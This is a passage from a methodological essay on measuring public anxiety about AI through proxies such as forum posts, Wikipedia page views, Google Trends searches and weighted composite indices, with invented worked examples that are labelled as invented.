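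Share prices had usually risen before the days when tone was most hopeful, then fell back over the following 20 days. Prices had usually fallen before days of high attention, and they kept falling afterwards. Recent returns predicted tone, while recent trading volume predicted attention. Tone worsened and attention rose after sharp falls in the market, but neither responded to sharp rises.

An index that combines the number of posts about AI with the share that are fearful can change for unrelated reasons. Suppose the release of a new AI model doubles the number of posts about AI from 1,000 to 2,000 a day, while the share of fearful posts drops from 20% to 15%. The number of fearful posts rises from 200 to 300. Newspapers could truthfully report either a 50% jump in fearful posts or a calmer discussion. Publishing the total and the fearful share separately lets readers see both changes.

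Attention is also more consistent across platforms than tone is. *The Social Signal*, a study of investor platforms, finds that the major platforms share more than two-thirds of the daily variation in attention to particular companies, but little of the variation in tone. If AI discussions are similar, an index of tone will depend heavily on which sites its builder chose.

### Machine-written posts and changing rules

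People now use language models to write some of the posts that an index would count. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, ran the commercial detector GPTZero on articles and posts from June 2022 to December 2024. On Seeking Alpha, where editors review each article, the average estimated probability that a text was machine-written rose from almost zero to 13.7% by late 2023. It fell after the site began to discourage such articles. On r/wallstreetbets, the average reached 7.1% by the end of 2024. In a test on texts of known origin, the detector was right 98% of the time.

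These figures are two years old, and language models have improved greatly since, so the share may well be higher now. Machine-written posts can distort a trend if their share of the total changes or their tone differs from that of other posts. On r/wallstreetbets, the estimated probability that a post was machine-written was 44% to 55% higher after periods of heavy buying by individual investors, and the tone of machine-written posts strongly predicted the tone of the comments that followed. An index could therefore contain the most machine-written text during the busiest weeks, when people are most likely to look at it, and some of the human replies would echo that text.

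A machine-written post may still express a real worry. A lorry driver who asks a chatbot to tidy up his complaint about driverless lorries is no less worried than one who types it himself. One person posting hundreds of complaints under different names would distort the index more. Cookson and colleagues removed accounts that posted more than 1,000 times in a day, which catches crude spam but not someone who spreads the same posts over fifty accounts. Calculating the index with and without suspected machine-written posts would show how much it depends on them.

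Platforms also change their rules. *The Social Signal* reports that when StockTwits changed its limit on message length, the information in the messages about share prices changed too. Wagner and Metzler found that r/wallstreetbets requires users to earn 100 points from other users' votes before posting and automatically deletes posts about cryptocurrency. On LessWrong, moderators review each newcomer's first contribution, and votes from established members count for more. If a forum introduced such a rule halfway through a series, the mood could seem to change suddenly because different people were posting.

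Losing access to a platform's data can end a series. Wagner and Metzler note that Twitter became much less useful for large studies after it became X and restricted access to its data. Even with access, an index builder who downloads old posts today gets only those that nobody has deleted, as Lachanski and Pav discovered. It is safer to save posts as they appear, keep a dated list of rule changes, and check for sudden changes that appear on only one platform.

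### New worries and the reasons for them

Posts are most valuable for showing what people are worried about. A survey can ask only about topics its designers have thought of, but forum users bring up new ones unprompted. In Wagner and Metzler's data, the share of posts about tariffs rose sharply around April 2025, when the Trump administration announced new trade measures. On LessWrong, the move towards tangible risks was visible within months of ChatGPT's release.

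Posts also contain people's reasons for being concerned. A survey counts two respondents who are "very concerned" about AI the same way, even if one has lost translation work and the other has read about bioweapons. Their posts would show this difference, which a ministry needs to know about when choosing between retraining schemes and laboratory security.

Some archives show how people came to a subject. Balakina and Seim (2026), in *Talking About Stocks*, followed 6.8 million Reddit users and reconstructed what each had discussed in the year before their first post about shares. They found several distinct routes, including one from forums about budgeting and retirement. A researcher could use the same method to find out whether people who post about AI for the first time come from forums for artists, parents or job-seekers.

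A few dozen posts are enough to show that a worry exists, even if they aren't a representative sample. A survey can then establish how common it is. A team that uses both posts and surveys could read a random batch of posts every week, list the worries its questionnaire leaves out, and add the most frequent ones to the next round.

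## Wikipedia page views and web searches

Many more people look up AI than post about it. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, estimates in its draft plan for 2026–27 that about 1.5 billion people read the site each month. Reading is private, so page views and web searches can cover people who would never write a forum post, buy a share or bet on a global catastrophe. The data are also free, and Wikipedia's page-view counts go back to 2015.

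Page views don't show why readers opened an article. Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026) lists the article on the Chernobyl disaster as the most viewed in English in June 2019, with 9.1 million views. An index of nuclear anxiety built from page views would have risen sharply that month, but the likely cause was a television drama about the accident that had just ended.

### What counts as a page view

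Wikimedia's *Page views* defines a page view as a successful request for a page's content, from a web browser or the mobile app. Edits don't count. Because the measure counts requests rather than people, one reader who opens an article five times adds five page views.

Wikimedia sorts page requests into three groups: "spider" for programs that identify themselves, such as search engines' crawlers; "automated" for programs that don't identify themselves but behave like machines; and "user" for everything else. Most charts show user views. Wikimedia explains in the help pages for its charting tool that these include views by editors, so a long dispute over the wording of an article on AI risk can raise the article's count.

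A redirect is a title, often an alternative spelling, that sends readers to an article with a different name. Wikimedia doesn't count these visits as views of the article itself, so an index builder has to find the redirects and add their counts. When editors rename an article, the old title normally becomes a redirect, and anyone still tracking the old title will see a sudden, steep drop in views.

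Wikimedia counts each language edition separately. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports that the English edition accounts for 49% of all human views since 2015, but only about 40% of its traffic comes from the United States. Most of the readers counted in a chart of "American" interest in AI may therefore live elsewhere. This problem would be smaller in an index for Germany or France, since about 77% of the traffic to the German and French editions comes from Germany and France respectively.

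The standard page-view counts don't record a reader's country, age or job, why the reader came, or whether the reader was worried. A separate monthly dataset shows how many visits to an article came from search engines, but it doesn't record the reader's country either.

### Bots among the readers

Petrillo and Müller of the Wikimedia Foundation attribute 35% of page views to bots in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a 2025 presentation. Pew Research Center counts more than 88 billion bot views in 2025. Wikimedia labels most of these views, so an index builder can exclude them, but views from bots that pass as people remain in the count.

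Around 2019, Wikimedia's engineers reported on Wikimedia Phabricator, their public task tracker, that bots officially accounted for about 20% of page views and that the true figure was perhaps 5–8% higher. One of their examples was a sudden spike in views of the article on line shafts, the rotating rods that once drove factory machinery. According to the tracker, they introduced better bot detection in 2020. In a series that runs from 2019 to the present, what counts as a human view therefore changes near the start.

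Wikimedia still sometimes counts bots as human readers. In the spring of 2025, its data showed an unusual surge of apparently human readers, many of them in Brazil. The Wikimedia Foundation investigated, found that many were bots built to evade detection, and reclassified several months of traffic. The corrected data showed human views about 8% below the same months of 2024. A researcher who used the original counts to report a rise in public interest that June might have had to withdraw the finding in October.

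Index builders can filter out some automated page views themselves by comparing an article's mobile and desktop views. People read on both kinds of device, while bot traffic usually appears to come from only one. Pew Research Center excluded any page with a mobile share below 5% or above 95%. It also dropped the article on Cleopatra, whose count researchers think is too high because Google's voice assistant uses her as an example query.

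### Poleg's tracker and the arithmetic of shares

Poleg publishes two charts about the same twenty English Wikipedia articles. Poleg's *Wikipedia Attention Tracker* compares each article's average daily views over the latest three days with its average over the previous 365. An article that normally gets 10,000 views a day and has just averaged 14,000 shows as 40% above normal. Comparing each article with its own past makes sense, because a popular subject would otherwise always look more urgent than an obscure one.

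Wikipedia gets fewer readers at weekends, however, so a three-day reading from Friday to Sunday will tend to be lower than one from Tuesday to Thursday. If an article's traffic is also shrinking by 8% a year, its latest readings will be about 4% below its yearly average even when nothing has happened.

Poleg's best-known figure comes from a different calculation, which divides a year's human views of the artificial intelligence article by that year's human views of all twenty articles. This share rose from 28.4% in 2019 to 41.0% in 2025.

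A share can rise while views fall. The figures below are invented, but chosen to give nearly the same percentages.

| | 2019 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of the AI article | 4.0 million | 3.5 million | −12.5% |
| Views of the other nineteen | 10.0 million | 5.0 million | −50% |
| AI's share | 28.6% | 41.2% | +12.6 points |

In this example, fewer people read about AI in 2025, and AI's share rose because interest in everything else fell faster.

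The real percentages imply that the AI article had 0.40 views for every view of the other nineteen articles in 2019 and 0.69 in 2025, an increase of about 75%. The same increase would result if views of the AI article rose by 75% while views of the others stayed the same, or if views of the others fell by 43% while views of the AI article stayed the same.

A loss of that size is possible. An analysis in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-produced newspaper, sampled 5,000 important articles and followed their views in the major languages from January 2016 to March 2026. Views of articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology fell by 43% to 85%, while biographies and geography lost less than 10% in half of the eight languages compared. Poleg's list covers a different period and different subjects, so these figures can't be applied to it directly. But they suggest that the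 rise from 28.4% to 41.0% may not mean more people were looking up AI. The underlying counts are public, and publishing them beside the share would show whether more people were.

Shares have one advantage over raw counts. If all the articles lose readers at the same rate, their shares stay the same, while raw counts fall as if interest had faded. This works only if readers can do without the comparison articles about as easily as they can do without the AI article. A basket of other technology articles would probably meet this condition better than a basket of biographies.

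Poleg describes the list as editorial and says that current events, article names and links within Wikipedia all affect the result. Keeping the list fixed stops anyone from adding a fashionable topic later, but it can't remove hindsight from the original choice, the same difficulty Alexander found in the early years of the democracy index. Poleg also notes that page views measure "attention—not sentiment".

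### Readers who no longer arrive

The Wikimedia Foundation says that nearly 90% of Wikipedia's visitors have historically arrived by searching Google and clicking on an article. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite lower industry estimates, of 70–80% for all search engines. Google now often answers questions itself in a summary above the links, called an AI Overview, and the Foundation calls the resulting loss of traffic structural.

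Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured how much of the loss the summaries cause. Google made the summaries standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France until 2025. The researchers compared search visits before and after the US launch for about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German. Monthly visits to the average English article fell from 4,222 to 3,559, which is 84.3% of the earlier level. Visits to the average German article fell from 624 to 557, or 89.2%. The researchers assume that English visits would have fallen by the same proportion as German visits without the summaries. Dividing 84.3 by 89.2 gives 0.945, so the summaries reduced English Wikipedia's search visits by about 5.5%. The same comparison with French articles gives 4.8%.

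The true effect on a search that shows a summary is probably larger, because many of English Wikipedia's readers live outside the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches. However, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the referral measure behind the result.

AI summaries can't explain the whole decline. German articles, which had no AI summaries, also lost a tenth of their search visits, although some of that loss is seasonal because the months before and after the launch fall in different seasons. In a personal essay in The Signpost in January 2026, a former chair of the Foundation's board cites an estimate that Wikipedia lost 23% of its monthly visits between 2022 and 2025. The former chair doubts that AI summaries are the main reason and blames a generational change.

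Chatbots also draw readers away from Wikipedia. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite work by Lyu and colleagues, who found that after ChatGPT's launch, views fell most for popular, recently created articles whose content resembled what ChatGPT would write. A nurse who is frightened that AI will replace her can now ask a chatbot and get a reply about nursing in her own country, and her question won't add to Wikipedia's page views or Google's search counts.

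Readers who leave Wikipedia for chatbots may also be more enthusiastic about AI than those who stay, since people who dislike AI have a reason to keep reading Wikipedia. The remaining readers could then be more anxious on average, even as falling page views made anxiety appear to decline. Nobody appears to have measured this.

Even a small loss of page views matters to an index if it is steady. If page views fall by 8% a year while public interest stays the same, an uncorrected series will be 22% lower after three years. A single change to Google's results page could also lower the Wikipedia signal in a composite and raise the forum signal in the same month. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after exposure to AI Overviews, which often link to Reddit.

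### How Google Trends calculates its scores

Google Trends, a free service, scores a phrase by its share of all Google searches in the same place and time. The highest point in the period the user has chosen gets a score of 100, and Google scales the rest to match. Google doesn't publish how many times people search for a phrase.

The values for past weeks therefore change whenever the date range changes. In the invented example below, an index builder downloads three weeks of data, then downloads them again a week later, after a big news story.

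| Week | Searches per million | Score in the first download | Score in the second download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 25 |
| 4 | 200 | – | 100 |

The score for week 2 has dropped from 80 to 20, even though nobody's behaviour that week has changed. If the builder had used the first download to write an article about high anxiety that week, readers who checked it later would think she had made the claim up.

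She can join the two downloads using a week they share. Week 3 scores 100 in the first and 25 in the second, so multiplying the second set by four puts week 4 at 400 on the first scale. The method works less well after a huge spike, because Google rounds scores to whole numbers. An ordinary week might then score 1, which could stand for anything from 0.5 to 1.5.

Google calculates scores from a random sample of searches, so two downloads of the same period can differ slightly. When Da and colleagues repeated their downloads, the versions usually correlated above 0.97. But they used fairly common phrases about the economy, and a sample will contain far fewer searches for a rare phrase such as "will AI kill my children". Averaging several downloads reduces the noise.

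Google Trends data go back to 2004, and over that long a period, searches for a phrase can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to mood. The OECD, which charts searches for AI topics, notes in *Google Trends Data* that analysts may need to remove the long-term trend first. In an anxiety index, doing so could also remove a slow rise in worry, which the index ought to show.

Rogers (2025), the data editor of Google Trends, writes in *Year in Search 2025* that people have begun to ask questions "in more conversational ways". Someone who once typed "AI job loss" may now type "should I worry about AI if I'm an accountant", and a count of the first phrase will leave out the new search.

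### Two vocabularies built with care

Anyone building a search index must decide which phrases reveal worry. Da and colleagues tried to rely on their own judgment as little as possible when choosing phrases for the FEARS index, which the case for proxies relied on.

"The Sum of All FEARS" started with 149 economic words that two standard dictionaries mark as positive or negative, such as "crisis" and "gold". Google supplied the ten searches most closely related to each word, which came to 1,245 after removing duplicates. Only 622 had enough daily data. Removing phrases unrelated to the economy, such as "postpartum depression", which came from "depression", left 118.

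For each phrase, Da and colleagues calculated the daily change in the logarithm of its score. Google divides both days' figures by the same maximum, which cancels out, so the change doesn't depend on the window. But Google provided daily scores for at most three months at a time, so the index has no value for the first trading day of each quarter. They also trimmed extreme values and removed weekly and seasonal patterns, since people search for economic terms more on Mondays and Tuesdays than later in the week. Finally, they divided each series by its standard deviation, because searches for "price of gold" vary nearly three times as much as searches for "inflation".

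Every six months, the researchers checked which phrases had tended to rise on days when the stock market fell, and averaged the 30 with the strongest link. They used only past data to choose the phrases, so the selection for early 2011 relied on data available at the end of 2010. This step also corrected for misleading dictionary labels. The dictionaries class "gold" as a positive word, but people search for gold prices when markets are falling, presumably because they want a safe place for their money.

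The index behaved much as a measure of investor anxiety should. When it rose, share prices fell that day and recovered over the next two days. Investors withdrew money from share funds the day after the rise and later moved money into bond funds.

An index builder can copy nearly all of this method for AI except the choice of phrases. Da and colleagues could select phrases by how searches for them moved with the stock market because they were studying investors, and falling prices are a reasonable sign of investors' fear. There is no comparable sign of public anxiety about AI. If a builder selected phrases whose searches rise when software shares fall, the search data would duplicate the share-price signal, including all its problems.

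The Climate Concern Index is closer to what an AI index would need, since it also deals with a slow-moving danger that people disagree about. Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *Clicks, Carbon, and Risk*, describe how they and their colleagues chose its American vocabulary. They gathered keywords from earlier research, used language models to suggest more, and checked that people really searched for them. The last step matters because language models readily produce phrases that sound plausible and that nobody types. (Google Trends now has its own Gemini models suggesting search terms, and Google warns that they may be inaccurate.)

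The resulting list has 112 queries in seven groups. Angelini and De Angelis combine three groups, on disasters, the threats of global warming, and general talk of a climate crisis, into an adverse index. They combine two others, on reducing emissions and on hopeful technology, into a solutions index. They leave summits and policy out of both because a search for "Paris Agreement" could come from someone hopeful or someone in despair.

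The adverse index has short, sharp spikes, often around extreme weather, while the solutions index moves more smoothly. Their correlation is 0.62, so neither could replace the other. The single index that combines all seven groups rises whether people are reading about floods or low-carbon technology.

Some of the labels are debatable, such as the placement of "aquaculture" under technological hope, since many people who search for it may be interested in farming fish. The word "concern" in the title is a bigger problem. Angelini and De Angelis interpret searches as a sign that people want information about something unsettled that may affect them, which is a careful description of attention rather than concern. Their vocabulary checks show that people use the phrases, but not how those people feel. Some of the spikes come from campaigns such as Earth Day, when many of the searchers could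 be schoolchildren doing homework.

### Does "is AI legal" express anxiety?

A study of American searches in 2025 used a simpler method to make a much bolder claim, that Americans were growing more anxious about AI, above all about regulation and privacy. The news site Cybernews and nexos.ai, a start-up that sells an AI platform to businesses, took Google Trends data from 1 January to 31 October and sorted AI-related phrases into five groups: regulation, privacy, bias, misinformation and jobs. Mulcrone, in *Why Is Anxiety About AI Tools Outpacing Enthusiasm?*, gives "is AI legal" as an example from the regulation group and "is AI private" from the privacy group.

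According to Allwork.Space's *AI Anxiety Surges In U.S. Workforce, Privacy Concerns Dominate* (2025), "is AI legal" and "AI regulations" were among the phrases with the strongest search interest. People can search for these phrases without being anxious. A shopkeeper might want to know whether she can print an AI-generated picture on mugs, a teenager might wonder whether he can get into trouble for using ChatGPT on his coursework, and a compliance officer might have to brief the board on a new state law. Some frightened people will use the same words, but search counts don't distinguish them from calm people.

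The study's largest spike suggests professional interest, like the compliance officer's. Mulcrone reports that searches about regulation and privacy rose 256% between the weeks of 25 May and 22 June. Cybernews linked the rise to political events, including a new Texas law on AI and a dispute in Congress over whether states should be allowed to regulate it. Those events gave lawyers, officials and journalists a reason to search whether or not they were anxious. They could also have alarmed other people, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

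The search "is AI private" is a somewhat better sign of anxiety, since a person who asks it probably has something to protect. But they may be making a routine check, with little worry.

The researchers should have been suspicious when jobs came last in the 2025 search data for most of the year. In the 2026 surveys, US adults were almost as likely to expect AI to reduce jobs as to expect it to harm privacy. Different years and questions explain some of the gap, but the choice of search terms may explain more. Someone who fears for her job is more likely to type "find a job", the example Da and colleagues gave, than "AI workforce impact".

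Scaling may have pushed the jobs group down further. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reports that job-related searches jumped 233% in the week of 19 October, when news of layoffs at Amazon came out, though at least one other account of the study mentions no notable increase. If the jump was real and that week scored 100, the week before scored 30. The scores for all earlier weeks would shrink in proportion, so the October spike would help make worry about jobs look low from January to September. This applies only if the researchers scaled each phrase or group separately. If they did, they also can't rank the five groups by their averages, because a phrase with steady traffic will average close to 100 and one with a single huge spike will average close to zero, even if more people searched for the second one.

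Before using a phrase such as "is AI legal" in an index, its builder could run a small survey, asking a few hundred people who recently searched for it what they wanted to know and how worried they were. The builder could also compare weekday and weekend searches. Searches made for work should drop on Saturdays, while those made by worried parents are unlikely to.

The Cybernews researchers said they hoped people would use the findings to make "more informed, responsible decisions", which describes people looking for information. The study provides decent evidence that American interest in AI law and privacy jumped in June 2025, but only weak evidence of anxiety.

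### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, the best-known attempt to replace a slow official measure with search data, failed. It used searches to estimate how many Americans had flu. Ginsberg and colleagues, from Google and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), described it in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). The CDC collects doctors' reports of the percentage of visits that involve flu-like illness, but publishes them a week or two late. Google could produce an estimate within a day.

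The researchers tested 50 million common search terms against the CDC's past figures and combined the 45 that matched best. On later data they had held back, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures across nine regions. This was excellent by the usual standards and much better than any result in the literature on AI anxiety.

Google Flu Trends later missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which arrived outside the normal season, and Google revised the model. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figure. Google stopped publishing them in 2015.

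Lazer and colleagues give two main causes. The first is that Google matched 50 million search terms against only 1,152 data points, so some terms fitted by chance. Searches about high-school basketball follow the flu closely because both have their season in winter. The original team removed such terms by hand, but others that only tracked winter could have stayed in, which would help explain why the model missed a flu outbreak in spring.

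The second is that Google kept changing its search engine. It began suggesting related searches in 2011, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes probably led more people to search for flu, and the model treated those searches as signs of illness. Alarming news coverage may have added to the overestimate in the winter of 2012–13, but Lazer and colleagues point out that it can't explain two years of errors.

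News coverage is the least serious of these problems for an anxiety index. Healthy people who search for flu because the news has frightened them inflate a count of the sick, but a measure of worry about flu should include them. Searches prompted by Google's own suggestions would distort both measures.

The first problem would be worse for an AI index. Flu Trends had weekly figures from nine regions, while Pew asks its question about concern roughly once a year. Five yearly results can be ranked in only 120 ways, so among 1,200 search terms that varied at random, about ten would rank the years exactly as Pew's survey does. Someone looking for terms that match the survey would find these and could mistake them for measures of concern.

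Lazer and colleagues also tested whether the searches were still useful for estimating current flu levels. The average error was 0.486 for Flu Trends alone, 0.311 for a forecast from the CDC's own older figures, and 0.232 for the two together. The forecast from older CDC figures was more accurate than Flu Trends, even though Flu Trends was built for speed. But adding the searches to that forecast cut its error by a quarter.

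For AI, this suggests using a survey to set the level and searches to adjust it between surveys. The gain could be much smaller than the one-quarter reduction in error for flu. When Wagner and Metzler added their Reddit indicator to a forecast of investors' mood, the error fell by only about 1%. An index builder could measure the gain for AI by testing searches against a frequent survey, such as a version of Jones's daily survey that asked about worry.

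## Combining the signals into one number

Share returns, probabilities and page views come in different units, so an index builder has to choose how to convert them to a common scale and how much weight to give each one. These choices can determine which of two weeks gets the higher anxiety score, even if nobody disputes the data.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a detailed guide to these choices. It deals with indices that compare countries, but most of its advice also applies to an index that compares weeks.

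### From four signals to one score

The builder starts by fixing each signal's direction, so that a higher score always means more anxiety. This is easy for fearful forum posts and harder for share prices, since fear of AI can push them either way. She then standardises each signal:

standardised score = direction × (this week's value − average value) ÷ standard deviation

The direction is +1 or −1, and the average and standard deviation come from a baseline period. Finally, she multiplies each score (z) by its weight (w) and adds the results:

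composite = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄

The weights add up to 1. The table applies the first formula to two invented weeks, counting a fall in AI-related share prices as fear. In the week of the economic scare, investors sell AI-related shares and few other people react. In the week of the extinction scare, a famous scientist's warning sends people to forums and Wikipedia, while investors take little notice.

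| Signal (all figures invented) | Average | Standard deviation | Economic scare | Score | Extinction scare | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares' weekly return relative to the market | 0% | 2 points | −6% | 3.0 | +1% | −0.5 |
| Share of AI forum posts expressing fear | 15% | 2 points | 16% | 0.5 | 20% | 2.5 |
| Market probability of an AI disaster | 10% | 5 points | 10% | 0.0 | 11% | 0.2 |
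| Daily views of articles on AI risk | 20,000 | 4,000 | 22,000 | 0.5 | 32,000 | 3.0 |

With equal weights, the economic scare has a score of (3.0 + 0.5 + 0.0 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 1.0. The extinction scare has a score of (−0.5 + 2.5 + 0.2 + 3.0) ÷ 4 = 1.3, so it looks somewhat worse.

Most dashboards show a number from 0 to 100. A simple conversion is 50 + 20 × composite, with a floor at 0 and a ceiling at 100, which gives 70 and 76. Another option is min-max scaling:

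index = 100 × (composite − lowest on record) ÷ (highest on record − lowest on record)

If the composite has ranged from −2 to 2, the two weeks get scores of 75 and 82.5. But if a later week reaches 3, those scores drop to 60 and 66, although the data for the two weeks haven't changed. With either formula, some readers will assume that 76 means 76% of the public is anxious.

A builder also needs a rule for extreme values. If a link on a popular website brought 200,000 views a day to the articles on AI risk, the page-view score would be 45, which would add more than 11 points to the equally weighted composite. The OECD recommends transforming very skewed data, for example by taking logarithms. A builder can also cap every score at 3.

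Missing values can also distort the index. Stock exchanges close at weekends, so a daily index has no new share score on Saturday. If the builder averaged only the other three signals, the index value for the economic scare would fall from 1.0 on Friday to 0.33 on Saturday. Carrying Friday's share score forward prevents this false drop, though an old score becomes less informative over a long holiday.

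### How weights change the result

If the builder trusts investors most because they have money at stake, she might give shares a weight of 0.55 and the other signals 0.15 each. The economic scare then scores as much worse than the extinction scare. If she instead keeps equal weights but counts a rise in AI shares as a sign of fear, the economic scare looks like a week of unusual calm.

| Method | Economic scare | Extinction scare |
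|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Shares 0.55, others 0.15 each | 1.8 | 0.58 |
| Equal weights, share signal reversed | −0.5 | 1.55 |

Fairly small changes in the weights can also reverse the order of the two weeks. Equal weighting gives shares a weight of 25%. If that weight rises above about 31% and the other three signals split the rest equally, the two weeks swap places. Few people could justify choosing 25% over 32%.

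Weights set how much a change in one signal counts relative to a change in another. In the invented data, equal weights make a two-point fall in AI shares count as much as 4,000 extra page views a day. With a weight of 0.55 on shares, the same fall counts as much as about 14,700 extra views. No theory of anxiety determines what the weights should be. The OECD calls all weights value judgements, including equal ones, however the builder arrives at them. If she added Google searches as a fifth equally weighted signal, searches and page views together would make up 40% of the index, even if she had never decided that attention mattered that much.

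She could ask experts or the public to divide 100 points among the signals. This spreads responsibility for the judgement and makes it visible, but people usually treat the points as a measure of importance, which they often aren't. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) gives the example of a dean who rates her staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If the three are unrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, publications account for 78% of the variation in the ratings.

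Standardising the scores fixes that problem but does not remove the effect of correlation. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and neither is correlated with publications, the squared correlation with the final rating is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could reasonably complain that the dean's "equal" weights give teaching nearly three times as much influence as research.

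The same thing could easily happen in an AI index. Suppose forum posts and page views have a correlation of 0.7 because the same news prompts both, while shares and the market probability are uncorrelated with each other and with the first two. With equal weights, the squared correlation with the composite is 0.54 for posts and for page views, but only 0.19 for each of the other two. Lowering the weights on posts and page views would bring these figures closer together. But the OECD warns against automatically lowering the weights of correlated signals, because they may still measure different things. In its example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website have a correlation of 0.88, yet both arguably deserve full weight.

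Adding scores also lets one signal cancel another. A week in which posts score 3 and shares score −3 gets the same composite as a week in which both score 0. A geometric mean, which multiplies the signals and takes a root, reduces this effect. For two signals at 90 and 10 on a 0–100 scale, the ordinary average is 50 and the geometric mean is 30. Lowering the composite for uneven scores makes sense when rating a country that should do well at everything, but it suits anxiety less, since alarm that appears in only one signal may still be real.

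### Rolling baselines and lasting change

Many indices compare each reading with the previous year, as Wagner and Metzler's Reddit indicator does. This rolling baseline works well when a website is slowly gaining or losing users, but it also hides a lasting rise in worry.

Suppose average daily page views rise from 20,000 to 30,000 and stay there, while the standard deviation of their ordinary fluctuations remains 4,000. The higher readings gradually enter the baseline and raise its average. For most of the year they also raise its standard deviation, because the baseline contains both old and new levels.

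| Time since the rise | Baseline average | Baseline standard deviation | Score of a typical day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 20,000 | 4,000 | 2.5 |
| 3 months | 22,500 | 5,900 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 25,000 | 6,400 | 0.8 |
| 9 months | 27,500 | 5,900 | 0.4 |
| 1 year | 30,000 | 4,000 | 0.0 |

After a year, the index is back to normal, although page views are still 50% above their original 20,000. If views then fell back to 20,000, the score would be −2.5 and the dashboard would show exceptional calm.

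Pew's surveys recorded a sharp rise in public concern about AI by 2023 and little change since. A signal that followed those figures perfectly would score about zero today if its builder used a one-year baseline.

A fixed baseline, such as the whole of 2025, keeps the change visible, but it also keeps every change in the data that is unrelated to worry. For example, if page views fell by 22% over three years because readers had moved to chatbots, the score would drop to −1.1. Paruolo and colleagues point out that standardised scores from different periods aren't comparable if the average and standard deviation have changed. A builder can publish both versions and label the rolling one "compared with the past year".

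### Principal component analysis

Some index builders choose the weights using a statistical method called principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the signals that varies most, given a limit on the overall size of the weights. This sum is called the first principal component. Signals that tend to rise and fall together get large weights, and a signal that moves on its own gets a small one.

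Suppose posts and page views have a correlation of 0.8, and shares and the market probability are uncorrelated with them and with each other. The first component then gives equal weight to posts and page views and none to the other two. It accounts for 45% of the total variation in the four signals. If the builder rescales these weights to add up to 1, the economic scare scores 0.5 and the extinction scare 2.75.

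With this method, the builder doesn't have to justify a particular weight, such as 0.55, and can see when several signals contain much the same information. But the method finds whatever the signals have in common, which may not be anxiety. When a company releases a popular new model, people post about it, look it up and bet on what will happen next, whether they are excited or afraid. For these signals, the component that explains the most variation may well reflect general interest in AI. A signal that rose with worry but not with product launches would then get a low weight, because it was only weakly correlated with the others.

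A component's name is the researcher's interpretation of the calculation. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scores 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient. The first component explains 70.7% of the variation in the index's six categories, and Rost interprets it as general "readiness". That is plausible, but national wealth or good universities could produce a similar pattern.

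In finance, Baker and Wurgler's widely used index of investor mood is the first principal component of six proxies (Alpha Architect, *Predicting stock returns with investor sentiment*, 2013). Huang, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Investor sentiment aligned* that such proxies also share noise unrelated to mood. They designed a new index to predict share returns and removed the shared noise, which made its predictions much better. Applying their method to AI anxiety would require a long series of survey results as the target, and Pew's series has only a handful of readings.

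Principal component weights also change when new data arrive or one extreme week enters the sample, and they are hard to explain to readers. Paruolo and colleagues mention an index of product market regulation whose developers replaced the method with a simpler and more transparent one.

### Do the errors cancel?

The best statistical argument for a composite is that every signal is wrong in its own way, so averaging several of them should cancel some of the errors. Suppose each signal equals true anxiety plus an error with variance σ², and the errors of different signals have an average correlation of ρ. The average of k signals then has an error variance of

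σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) ÷ k

This follows from adding the k variances and the k(k − 1) covariances between different errors, which average ρσ², and dividing by k².

If the errors are uncorrelated, ρ is zero and averaging four signals cuts the error variance to a quarter of σ², the variance for a single signal. If ρ is 0.6, the variance is σ² × (1 + 3 × 0.6) ÷ 4, or 0.70σ². The typical error then falls by only 16%, about as much as it would from averaging 1.4 independent signals.

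| Number of signals | Worth in independent signals, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.3 | 1.7 |

In the last column, even a thousand signals would be worth less than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the general problem and found that the loss of precision can be remarkably large. Once an index has a few signals that share their errors, adding one that goes wrong for different reasons would help more than adding another of the same kind.

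Shared errors usually come from a news story that affects every signal at once. An essay like Citrini's can lead investors to sell, forum users to argue, traders to change their bets and curious readers to open Wikipedia, all in a few days. The four signals may then look like independent evidence that the public is frightened, even though they all rose because of one essay that most people never read.

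Averaging the signals protects against errors that affect only one of them. Bots that inflate Wikipedia's page views have no effect on share prices, and a forum's new posting rule doesn't change the price of a contract. Averaging works even better when errors move in opposite directions, as when a change to Google's results page sends fewer people to Wikipedia and more to Reddit.

Combining the signals doesn't reduce a bias they all share. People who avoid the subject of AI because it worries them are missing from every signal, and adding more signals of the same kind won't correct for their absence.

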